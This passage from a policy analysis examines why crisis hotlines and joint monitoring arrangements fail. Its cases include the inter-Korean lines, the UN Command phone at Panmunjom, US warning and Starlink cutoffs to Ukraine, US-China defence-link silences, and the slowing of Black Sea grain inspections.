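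Political acts by Seoul or its allies usually caused the closures, and several of these acts had nothing to do with safety at the border. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea unresponsive to regular contact via inter-Korean liaison line* links the 2020 closure to the leaflets and the two later ones to joint exercises. Sources sometimes name different triggers for the same closure. Inquirer's *What we know about inter-Korean hotlines, unique symbol for testy ties* dates the 2016 break to a period of North Korean missile and nuclear tests, while South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) ties it to the closure of Kaesong. The two accounts are compatible, since Seoul closed the complex in response to the tests.

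North Korea has also started answering calls again when it wanted better relations. The telephone link on the western military line resumed in January 2018, shortly before the North took part in the Winter Olympics in the South. The Korea Times' *Two Koreas reopen cross-border communication line* (2021) reports that both governments presented the July 2021 reopening as a step toward better relations. The North cut the lines again two weeks later, and they stayed closed until 4 October, according to Janes.

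Equipment rarely seems to have been the obstacle. When the lines reopened in 2018, liaison officers spoke mostly over consoles from the 1970s, each the size of a small refrigerator. The exception was the eastern military line, which a forest fire destroyed. The defence ministry dates the fire to November 2010, but the Korea Times' *Two Koreas fully restore western military communication line* (2018) reports that the line was blocked in 2011 and that the fire came in 2013. The line was still out of service in July 2018. The hotline operators recovered quickly from the Finnish farmer's accident because both governments wanted the link back, while the Korean line stayed broken for at least five years.

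The current silence looks different from the earlier ones. In late 2023 Kim Jong Un, the North's leader, declared that the two Koreas were hostile states, and in April 2024 the North began fortifying the border. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, confirmed in June 2026 that all official channels with the North were down, according to VietnamPlus' *Tổng thống Hàn Quốc xác nhận không còn kênh liên lạc* (2026). In December 2025 Lee had offered to restore them, but Kommersant's *Пхеньян проигнорировал призыв Сеула начать переговоры об окончании войны* (2026) reports that Pyongyang has turned down or ignored his proposals. In October 2026 Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said the North meant to remove any need for contact with the South, according to Vedomosti's *КНДР заявила об отказе от взаимодействия с Южной Кореей* (2026). If this is settled policy rather than a protest, an ordinary concession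 probably won't be enough to reopen the lines.

### The phone at Panmunjom that North Korea still answers

The United Nations Command, a US-led force that oversees the 1953 armistice, has its own phone line to the North Korean army. It connects the command's duty officer with Panmungak, a building 80 metres north of the border. In 2013 North Korea declared the armistice void and cut the line. Asia Business Daily's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command* recounts that the command then used megaphones at the border to deliver its messages. The two sides restored the line in July 2018.

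The UN Command's phone to the North Korean army has kept working while the North's lines to Seoul have not. In July 2023, three months into the current silence, *US and North Korea still have ways to talk though no diplomatic ties*, an AP explainer by Hyung-Jin Kim (2023), called the phone one of the most reliable ways for the United States to reach the North. The explainer was prompted by the case of Travis King, an American soldier who had run across the border. Washington had asked the North about him and received no reply, so even a reliable phone did not guarantee an answer. In October 2026, Lieutenant General Scott Winter, the command's deputy commander, said it still spoke to the North Korean army twice a day (*UNC deputy commander stresses 'careful, transparent' approach after DMZ mine blast*, The Korea Times, 2026).

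Pyongyang has not explained why it keeps using this phone and ignores the others. One plausible reason is that its quarrel is with Seoul, and ignoring an American-led command would do little to punish Seoul. Another is that the North's army and the command have practical matters to discuss. North Korean troops have been laying mines and building fences near the border, where soldiers on the other side could mistake the work for an incursion. The command says it has used its contacts with the North's army to prevent such mistakes.

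The North may also have seen the command as fairer than Seoul. In June 2026 South Korea's government called the North's fences and mines a breach of the armistice. The command disagreed, saying the armistice allows them if they stay north of the border and the North brings in no heavy weapons. It described its work as "apolitical, military-to-military" in a fact sheet covered in The Korea Herald's *UNC reaffirms N. Korea's border-hardening measures not in violation of Armistice Agreement*. The line's narrow purpose and neutral tone reduce what the North would gain by closing it. The 2013 closure fits this explanation, because the North was then rejecting the armistice that gives the command its role.

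A mine explosion on 21 September 2026 showed that a working phone line may do little. The blast injured three South Korean soldiers, two of them seriously, as they cleared a path for the command's own investigators. Winter would not say whether the command had contacted Pyongyang about it, only that the command reports such incidents to the North "straight away". At first the command found only that a mine on the southern side breached the armistice, and critics in Seoul thought the command too passive. By November, a joint investigation by the command and the South Korean military had concluded that the North planted the mines deliberately, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026). Pyongyang denies this. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the two Koreas to resume military communications.

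The northern end of the pink phone is in Panmungak, a building that North Korea controls. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea covers inter-Korean border building in screens for apparent renovation work* reported in July 2026 that screens had surrounded the building since April. Winter's remarks came three months later, so the work does not seem to have interrupted the calls.

### Warnings for Ukraine

Partners can also cut each other off. Ukraine cannot detect distant missile launches by itself, so its air defences rely on launch warnings from the United States and other partners. Ukraine also guides many drones over satellite links that the American company SpaceX provides. In both cases the supplier can stop the service even when Ukraine's own equipment works.

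The United States did this openly in March 2025, when American officials confirmed that they had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine a few days after President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, quarrelled in the Oval Office. They resumed it on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire. The United States lost little safety by pausing and got a concession within about a week, which may well have encouraged it to use such a pause again.

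In October 2026 Zelenskyy said that a ballistic missile had struck Kyiv without the usual warning from Ukraine's partners. People in the city heard at least five explosions before the air-raid sirens sounded. According to Military Times, Trump had reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil facilities. He had then announced a ceasefire on energy targets, which neither country had confirmed. Ukraine held its fire for two or three days, but Russia did not.

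Soon afterwards, Ukrainian units across the country reported that drones and vehicles were losing their satellite connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had restricted Starshield, the military version of its Starlink service, without notice. Ukraine's defence ministry said this hampered interceptor drones, mid-range strike drones, reconnaissance and supply. Trump denied that Starlink or missile warnings had been interrupted.

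The evidence for a limit on the satellite links is the stronger of the two. A setting in the supplier's software could easily disconnect equipment all over the country at roughly the same speed, but a fault would be unlikely to. That does not show who ordered the limit or why. SpaceX might have wanted to stop Russian drones from using its network. Trump's denial could be literally true if the service kept working below the limit.

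The missing warning is harder to judge. Someone may have withheld it, or the American system may have missed the launch or reported it too late. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications adviser to Zelenskyy, said at first that he did not want to believe the United States would leave Ukraine without this information. The earlier threat and the 2025 pause make a deliberate cut plausible but do not prove it.

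A warning feed is silent whenever nothing is flying, so Ukraine cannot tell a quiet night from a broken or withdrawn feed until something explodes. If the supplier sent a short test signal every few minutes, as the hotline's operators do every hour, Ukraine would quickly notice if the whole feed stopped. It would still not notice if the supplier kept sending test signals but held back particular warnings.

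If Washington meant to force Ukraine to spare Russian oil facilities, it failed. Zelenskyy, who told the Financial Times "We're done," ended the pause in strikes that Wednesday, while the reported restrictions were still in place.

### Japan and South Korea in 2019

Japan and South Korea signed an agreement in November 2016 to share military intelligence directly, mainly about North Korea. South Korea is closer to the launch sites and can track a missile's early flight, while Japan's radars and satellites are better placed to follow missiles that fall toward the Sea of Japan. The agreement renewed automatically every year unless one side gave 90 days' notice.

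On 22 August 2019 South Korea announced that it would let the agreement end, amid a trade dispute with Japan that had nothing to do with North Korean missiles. In July Japan had tightened controls on exports of materials that South Korean chip makers needed, and in August it had removed South Korea from a list of trusted trading partners. The dispute stemmed from South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War.

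The notice period kept the agreement in force until late November, and the United States spent the time pressing Seoul to reverse its decision to leave. On 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to end, Seoul suspended that decision, and Japan agreed to hold talks on its export controls but did not lift them. South Korea formally restored the agreement only in March 2023, as relations improved. If Seoul had been able to leave overnight, the two sides would have had to negotiate with the data already cut off.

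Disputes like this are not unusual between allies. *Why a spate of public disputes is déjà vu* (Bosack, 2026) lists the sharing of intelligence on North Korean threats among recent public disagreements between Washington and Seoul.

### Technical remedies and their price

The simplest protection is for each side to have its own terminal, spare parts and people who can repair it. The cost is modest for a government. A five-year contract for linguists and technical support at Fort Detrick was worth $8.4 million, or about $1.7 million a year, and the station had a staff of 16. But owners control a terminal only if it works without the supplier's permission. Ukrainian units with a Starshield terminal can still lose the connection when SpaceX changes a setting. Owning a terminal also doesn't make the other side answer, as the Korean lines show.

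Having each side supply a circuit protects a link against accidents and against the withdrawal of one supplier. Suppose each circuit is out of order 2 percent of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If the faults are independent, two circuits are out together for about three and a half hours a year, and three for about four minutes. But if one government shuts down the whole link for five days a year, extra circuits do not shorten those 120 hours. The protection also takes time and money. The hotline's satellite circuits entered service more than six years after the 1971 agreement, and both sides had to have a satellite system first. Ukraine has no comparable system to offer in exchange for American warnings.

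Local copies work for information that stays useful, such as maps, pictures of fixed sites, software and encryption keys. The year's supply of spare parts in the 1963 agreement served the same purpose for hardware. A copy costs little to store, but someone has to keep it up to date, and a supplier may refuse to hand over files that reveal how it gathers intelligence. Copies don't help with launch warnings, which become useless within minutes.

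Agreed notice before a cut gives the dependent side time to prepare or negotiate. A supplier government that must wait 90 days cannot use a sudden closure to show anger. The notice period also gives the two sides a deadline to bargain around, as Seoul did in 2019. A government can still leave once the period ends, or break its promise in an emergency. Even a day's notice would be valuable for a missile-warning feed, since a city could tell residents to act on less certain alarms or spend the night in shelters.

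Substitute suppliers offer the most protection to a country that depends on someone else's data, but they are usually the most expensive remedy. During the 2025 pause, France said it was giving Ukraine its own intelligence. Few countries have satellites that can detect a missile launch by its heat, and a European feed that relied on American satellites would fail along with the American one. Ukraine would also have to connect a new feed to its alarms and test it before it was needed. Even a partial substitute would help. If other partners could supply half the warnings, an American cut would do less harm, and the threat of one would give Ukraine less reason to make concessions.

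## Lines that ring unanswered

Ukraine loses its warnings when a supplier stops sending them. Between the United States and China, the equipment works at both ends, but in a crisis the Chinese side often doesn't answer, or the person who answers has no permission to say anything. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence telephone link between the two militaries, described the pattern in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. Chinese staff picked up American test calls and thanked Americans who rang with holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then, he said, "Nothing would happen."

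### What the two governments agreed

In January 1998 the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), which officials usually call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It does not set up a phone line. Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days to discuss safety at sea, working groups study particular topics, and the two sides can arrange special meetings. Both must approve the agenda, so either can hold up a meeting by rejecting it. A party must give three months' notice to leave the agreement, but if it "cannot participate" in a meeting, it only has to say so in writing. China could therefore stay away for 20 months from August 2022 without leaving the agreement.

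The two foreign ministers announced a phone link between the presidents in April 1998. President Bill Clinton had promised at an earlier summit in Washington that it would let the two leaders confer "at a moment's notice".

The defence chiefs waited another decade for a hotline. American officials proposed one in the early 2000s, and President George W. Bush raised it with China's president, Hu Jintao, in September 2007. The Pentagon announced a formal agreement in February 2008, as Patterson (2008) reported in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. In the first call, that April, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, congratulated China's new defence minister on his promotion, according to Baker (2008) in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*.

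Officials use the defence link by appointment. The US Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the procedure, which the two sides wrote into an annex that year. The caller normally gives 48 hours' notice. The written request names both speakers, the reason for the call, the type of line, and a preferred and an alternative time. The other side should reply yes or no in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice, and if the requested officer is unavailable, either side may propose a deputy or someone of lower rank.

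Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, count the 48-hour notice period among the link's drawbacks. Because of the crisis exception, the notice period cannot by itself explain any silence since 2015. The procedure is also weak because it is voluntary and its annex doesn't list the events that count as a crisis. The 24 hours allowed for a reply apply even in an emergency, so a caller could wait a full day for a yes while both sides followed the rules.

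### From Belgrade to the balloon

On 7 May 1999 American aircraft taking part in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Clinton wanted to tell China's president, Jiang Zemin, that it was a mistake and ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the US ambassador inside the US embassy in Beijing. He asked for a phone call and got no response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). The following Monday Jiang spoke to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, over the hotline between Moscow and Beijing.

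Jiang took Clinton's call on the night of 14 May, a week after the bombing. By then Clinton had apologised in public, written to Jiang, and received the Chinese ambassador at the White House. *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Jiang told Clinton he had received the letter and noticed the apology. The call added little to what the letter and the ambassador had already conveyed, and Jiang used it to demand a full investigation.

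On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed on China's Hainan Island. Freeman and McFarland recount that the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the foreign ministry and waited 12 hours for an answer. Kan (2013) writes in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for the US Congress, that the Chinese military held the 24 crew members for 11 days and that Jiang demanded an apology. The defence link did not exist yet, and calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh.

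In March 2009, when the defence link was a year old, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, described the American call on the link in Fortune: "No one answered. It just rang." Officers from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later, a delay that the rule they wrote in 2015 would have allowed.

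A late conversation can still be useful. Paul Haenle worked on China at the White House in 2009, when Chinese fishing vessels harassed the surveillance ship *Impeccable*, probably in the same incident. Haenle (2021) says in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore* that direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve it. He warns that incidents settled this way rarely make the news, so the famous failures give too bleak a picture.

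In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The Americans asked for it back by radio, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but ignored the request. Neither side seems to have used the defence link. China returned the drone within a week.

The call that worked was the one General Mark Milley made in autumn 2020 to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Washington knew what to say partly because unofficial contacts had passed on Chinese fears. It was also the only call in this series that an American made before anything had happened.

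In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and Milley both failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. China fired missiles over the island, rehearsed a blockade and suspended military contacts with the United States. According to Karson and Koh, China never formally suspended the defence link but made it effectively unusable by cancelling the talks around it.

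Part of this silence began before Pelosi's trip. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March 2023 that he had asked every month for a year and a half to speak to the Chinese generals responsible for the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They never replied, according to Semafor's *Beijing and DC’s military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying*. His requests therefore began around September 2021, about 11 months before Pelosi arrived in Taipei.

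The next failure came in February 2023, when Beijing refused Austin's call after the balloon incident. The 2015 procedure permits a refusal because it requires only a yes or a no.

### Contacts since the balloon

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to restore military contacts. In April 2024 officials met in Hawaii under the maritime agreement for the first time in nearly two years (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). By then the Pentagon had reported more than 180 Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The two militaries had therefore stopped discussing dangerous encounters while those encounters were becoming more frequent.

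Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, spoke by video in September 2024 with Wu Yanan, the general in charge of China's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. Paparo urged an end to dangerous tactics there, according to The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk*. Two months later China's defence minister declined to meet Austin. It was the first breakdown in the talks in a year, Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. India's IDSA concluded in *China Military Digest September 2025* (2025) that the revived dialogues had not produced a reliable crisis link between senior leaders or between forces at sea.

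On 31 October 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, with Paparo sitting beside him. In early November Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the scholar Zhuo Hua, who thought the presence of frontline commanders at the meeting showed that both sides cared about managing risk. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual that would probably have no practical effect.

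In early September 2026, Adm. Samuel Paparo met General Yang Zhibin at a conference in Victoria, Canada. U.S. Pacific Command's *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo's Meetings* (2026) describes it as their first meeting in person. Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* (2026) describes it as the end of a two-year gap. Yang heads the command responsible for the Taiwan Strait, one of the posts that Aquilino had tried to reach every month.

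On 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that delegations also met under the maritime agreement in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November 2026. They reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

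All these contacts took place while relations were improving. They show that Chinese officers will meet at an agreed time, as they did in earlier calm periods. A crisis call would be a much harder test, and the two militaries have not reported one since the meetings resumed.

### Reasons given in Beijing

Chinese officials have been fairly open about why they withhold contact. In 2021 Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing its forces in the region. Kan lists other obstacles that the Chinese military has cited when suspending contacts: American reconnaissance, arms sales to Taiwan, legal limits on military exchanges, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Few of these concern the kind of incident that might prompt a call.

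More broadly, Freeman and McFarland write, Beijing thinks the root cause of instability is Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and "core interests", and it regards the American focus on crisis lines as a distraction. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. The Belgrade case makes that suspicion understandable, since Clinton was calling to limit the damage from something his own forces had done.

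Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and wants to keep a high level of secrecy. In 2021, some Chinese experts told Haenle that the Chinese military had given priority to deterring the United States near China's coast, and that contacts that reduce American uncertainty could weaken that deterrence. If this is right, silence is useful to Beijing even when nothing has angered it, which might help explain why Aquilino heard nothing in the months before Pelosi's visit.

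Other Chinese experts want more contact. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, called in 2021 for renewed high-level exchanges to "enhance trust and dispel doubts". Another scholar told Haenle that the arrangements with Washington were rudimentary compared with those between the Cold War superpowers. Official statements have also become warmer. In November 2026 Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesman, said China valued strategic communication with the US military, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

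### Three explanations against the record

Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2023 that China closed and reopened channels to show displeasure or approval toward Washington. Jiang's conduct in 1999 supports the view that the silence is deliberate, since he took Yeltsin's call while Clinton waited. China also suspended military exchanges after Washington notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. Kan describes how the Chinese military repeatedly stopped contacts and then used the timing of their return as leverage.

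Washington has withheld contacts too. It suspended them after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, limited them after the 2001 collision, and called off its secretary of state's visit to Beijing during the balloon episode. But these were visits and exchanges, not crisis calls from China.

A deliberate choice not to answer is a weaker explanation for 2001 and 2009. In both cases the Chinese side replied within about a day, while the dispute was still going on. Prueher got his answer while China still held the American crew and the two governments had settled nothing. A government that wanted to punish Washington with silence would have had little reason to stop so soon.

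Those two delays make more sense if the people who received the calls needed permission to speak. A junior Chinese official who risks suspicion by talking to foreigners is safer refusing a call than connecting it. In 1969, during border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, the Soviet premier tried to reach Mao Zedong by hotline. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to put him through. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, later laughed about it when he told President Nixon that the operator had acted without orders.

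The problem also exists at the top of the defence ministry. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces, while the ministry handles contacts with foreign militaries. A defence secretary who reaches the defence minister is therefore talking to someone who cannot order ships to turn around. Austin seems to have tried to get around this in 2021, when he tried three times and failed to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission. Chinese media accused him of ignoring protocol and said he should have approached the minister.

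Before the defence link opened, the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S.-China Military Hotline a Model for Cross-Strait CBM* raised the question of which Chinese department would receive the calls.

Someone in Beijing had enough authority to decline the call about the balloon and to defend the refusal publicly five days later, so lack of authority does not explain it. That explanation also fits 2020 poorly, when the Chinese side accepted a call about whether the United States was preparing to attack, a subject on which no junior officer could have improvised. The leadership may have approved that conversation in advance because it was already worried.

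Freeman and McFarland suggest that the two governments disagree about what a crisis is. Beijing feared an attack in 2020, but after the United States shot down the balloon, no further American strike seemed likely. The drone seizure in 2016 may also have looked minor to Beijing. But this explanation doesn't fit Pelosi's visit well, because Beijing fired missiles over Taiwan and can hardly have thought the situation routine.

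The ratings below are judgements from the public record about how well each explanation accounts for the outcome.

| Case | Wait for a reply | Choice to withhold | No authority to reply | Different idea of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | One week | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Hainan, 2001 | 12 hours | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Surveillance ship, 2009 | About 24 hours | Weak | Strong | Possible |
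| Underwater drone, 2016 | Receipt only | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reassurance, 2020 | Call accepted | Possible | Weak | Strong |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | No reply | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Balloon, 2023 | Refused | Strong | Weak | Possible |

A lack of authority seems to delay contact by hours or a day, while a political decision can stop it for a week or for many months. The 2015 annex provided for deputies, which allows a rough check. If authority had been the main obstacle, waits should have become shorter after 2015. Instead, the three earlier crises all ended in a conversation, and the requests of 2022 and 2023 did not. Relations also worsened over those years, which may have hidden a small benefit from the annex.

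### Giving the duty officer something to say

A voice call conveys nothing until someone of suitable rank agrees to speak, whereas a text arrives regardless. If Prueher had been able to send one in 2001, he could have told the Chinese side within minutes that the plane had been in a collision, that 24 people were aboard, and that Washington wanted to know whether they were safe. The ministry would have had those facts during the 12 hours it spent deciding how to respond. Christian Ruhl, who proposed a text-only line between the two countries, also argues that such a line would be easier to protect against damage in a conflict.

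The first hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text for similar reasons, but the United States and China have not announced a text hotline. They already exchange written requests for calls, and each request includes a reason. A defence secretary could put the whole message there, so the other side would receive it even if it refused the call. The Chinese side might object that this misuses the request, so the two militaries would do better to agree on it beforehand.

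The receipt that Ruhl wants his text line to offer could be automatic or sent by an officer. An automatic receipt can confirm within seconds that a message arrived, but not that anyone has read it. An officer can confirm that the message has gone to a named office, which tells the sender much more, but needs permission to do so. A sensible design would use both, with the automatic receipt as the minimum.

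The drone seizure accidentally tested the second type. The Chinese crew acknowledged the American messages, so the Americans knew they had been heard, but they didn't get the drone back that day. An acknowledgment rules out one dangerous possibility, that the message never arrived, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It also prevents the recipient from claiming ignorance later, so a government that values ambiguity may refuse even to acknowledge messages.

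Leaders could also approve replies in advance. A duty officer would choose from a short list: the message has reached the leadership, the crew are alive and receiving medical care, or a named officer will call by a stated hour. None of these replies would admit fault or concede a claim. The reply about the crew would have been very useful to Washington in 2001.

The list should probably avoid statements about military intentions. An officer who reads out an approved statement that forces are on normal alert could be wrong that day, and one false reassurance would damage trust in the rest of the list. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the United States and China both accepted, gives ships' crews a similar set of standard signals and phrases to use when they meet. The two defence ministries have not published an equivalent for their own link, and the closest Sedney's counterparts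 came to one was "We'll check."

The two governments have tried deputies more directly than any other remedy, at least on paper. The 2015 annex lets either side offer a substitute if the requested officer is unavailable, but it doesn't name any, and a substitute without instructions can do no more than the person they replace. Freeman and McFarland propose a permanent, non-political coordinator for China attached to the US National Security Council, so that Beijing would deal with the same person through changes of administration. That would help with American turnover, but the harder problem is on the Chinese side, where Washington has no say over appointments.

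A named officer also needs a defined area of responsibility. A senior colonel, the deputy director of a bureau, led the Chinese side of the working group that met in November 2026. A Chinese analyst who asked not to be named considered such groups too junior, and said existing arrangements could handle collisions and close encounters but not a confrontation over Taiwan or a crisis involving nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News relayed these remarks from the South China Morning Post.

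The unsigned memorandum is the obvious place to settle which events require an answer, and from whom. Washington seems to be moving more slowly than Beijing to finish it. Three people familiar with the talks told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. One of the three people thought Beijing wanted to conclude it. The text was still unfinished in early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

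## Joint centres and monitoring missions that need one side's permission

China's defence ministry can leave an American call unanswered because no American is in the room. Ignoring the other side is harder in a joint centre, where staff from both sides work together, but a centre also gives each government more ways to stop the work than a phone line does. A host can refuse visas or entry, and a member can send too few inspectors or none. The mandate may run out on a fixed date unless every member agrees to extend it. If one member also commands the forces that the centre is meant to restrain, the centre's decisions hold only while those forces follow them.

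### How a grain ship got through Istanbul

Russia's invasion in February 2022 stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On 22 July 2022 Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye signed an agreement in Istanbul to let grain out through three of them: Odesa, Chornomorsk and Yuzhny (which Ukraine calls Pivdennyi). The agreement, the UN's *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, created a Joint Coordination Centre with four delegations, one from each signatory and one from the UN.

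A ship needed the centre's approval at several stages. Ukraine's port authority applied to register it, and the delegations reviewed the list of applicants every day. The ship then waited in Turkish waters for inspectors from all four delegations to check it for unauthorised cargo and people. The centre scheduled its passage, and each delegation informed its own military. In the corridor, the crew reported their position every two hours, while warships, military aircraft and drones had to keep an agreed distance. After loading, the ship returned by the same route and a team inspected it again.

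Russia could hold up a ship at registration or at either inspection. Its navy could make the corridor too dangerous to use, and its diplomats could object when the agreement came up for renewal. The agreement set no minimum number of teams or inspections, only an "agreed upon, required number of personnel", so Russia could slow the centre down without breaching a numerical requirement.

### Three days without Russian inspectors

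Russia suspended its part in the agreement on 29 October 2022, after drones attacked its warships at Sevastopol. According to the UN (2022), the Russian delegation told the other delegations the next day that it was leaving the inspections indefinitely but would keep talking and help settle urgent matters remotely. The UN and Türkiye proposed to field ten inspection teams, Ukraine accepted, and the UN informed the Russian delegation.

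On 31 October UN and Turkish teams inspected 46 ships, the UN (2022) reported, and 14 ships sailed through the corridor. The teams inspected 36 more ships on 1 November and five on 2 November, when the queue was much shorter. Russia returned on 3 November, saying that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use the corridor for attacks. The UN and Turkish teams had cleared 87 ships in three days, whereas all four delegations together cleared only 70 between 1 June and 14 July 2023.

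The comparison slightly favours the substitute inspectors, who were working through a queue of loaded ships and may have searched them less thoroughly than inspectors from a country at war would have. The UN called the arrangement ["temporary and extraordinary"] and planned no sailings for 2 November, although it still had inspectors. Other countries could do the Russian inspectors' work, but they could not promise that the Russian navy would leave the ships alone.

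### Fewer inspections each month

Ukraine had accused Russia of deliberate delay before the suspension. UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine calls on world to demand Russia stop artificial delays* reports a ministry's complaint that Russian inspectors had been prolonging their checks since 14 October and that more than 165 ships were stuck near the Bosphorus. But the UN (2022) reported that some 120 ships were already due for inspection on 7 October, and that loaded ones waited nine days on average.

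In the first six days of October the centre inspected 11 ships a day. The average for the whole month was 10.6, but that presumably includes the 46 ships inspected on 31 October. Without them, the rate from 7 to 30 October was about nine a day. This modest slowdown came on top of a shortage of inspectors. Kyiv said that exports in the first three months could have been 30 to 40 percent higher if Russia had not blocked inspections, according to CFTS's *17 vessels pass through humanitarian maritime corridor in 2 days*. The UN (2022) estimated that the empty ships waiting on 24 October could have carried about 1.9 million tonnes, which was 22 percent of what had left Ukraine by then.

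The evidence for 2023 is much stronger. The figures in the table come from UN updates of June and July 2023.

| Month | Inspections per day | Ships leaving Ukraine | Exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.6 |
| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.9 |
| October | 10.6 | 180 | 4.2 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.6 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.7 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.0 |
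| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.4 |
| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.9 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.8 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.3 |
| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.0 |
| July (to 14th) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.3 |

Much of the delay does not show up in export tonnage. Ukraine exported 3.9 million tonnes in both September and March, although the centre was inspecting about half as many ships a day by March. Shippers had switched to larger vessels, which spread the cost of a long wait over more grain, and the average cargo had doubled from 22,000 to about 45,000 tonnes. Tonnage alone would not have shown a serious problem until April.

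Inspections also took longer, with the average rising from 2 hours 32 minutes in March to 3 hours 27 minutes in May. Ship size doesn't explain the change, because the average cargo fell slightly between those months. The share of inspections lasting more than three hours rose from one in ten in January to more than half in May.

Slower searches account for only part of the fall in inspections. In February the teams completed 5.3 inspections a day at 2 hours 12 minutes each, or nearly 12 hours of work. In July they completed 0.8 a day at 4 hours 12 minutes each, or less than three and a half hours. If they had still worked nearly 12 hours a day in July, they would have cleared almost three ships a day. The rest of the fall came from inspections that never began. From 1 to 4 June there were none, because the parties could not agree which ships to inspect.

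The UN rarely named the party responsible for these disagreements. When the centre went from three inspection teams to two in late May, the UN did not say who had cut the third. But the UN (2023) did report that Russia had told the centre it would limit registrations for Yuzhny as long as its ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, was not being exported. Yuzhny had handled more than a third of the grain. No ship was allowed to go there after 29 April. By July, 29 ships were waiting for the centre's approval, and the centre had approved none since 27 June. *Ukraine Says Russia Again Blocking Black Sea Grain Export Deal* (Polityuk, 2023) reported Ukraine's claim that Russia was blocking registrations for all three ports.

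Russia's announcement about Yuzhny shows that it restricted traffic to that port deliberately. The evidence that it also slowed the searches deliberately is indirect but strong, since the slowdown worsened while Russia was openly withholding registrations to get its ammonia moving. The centre stayed formally open throughout, so counting the days it was closed would have shown no problem in the spring of 2023.

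### From 120 days to 60, and then one

The Black Sea grain agreement was to last 120 days and could renew automatically for "the same period" unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or modify it. Mostafa (2022), in *Black Sea grain deal extended for four months, Ukraine and Russia say*, reported that the first renewal, in November 2022, was for 120 days without changes.

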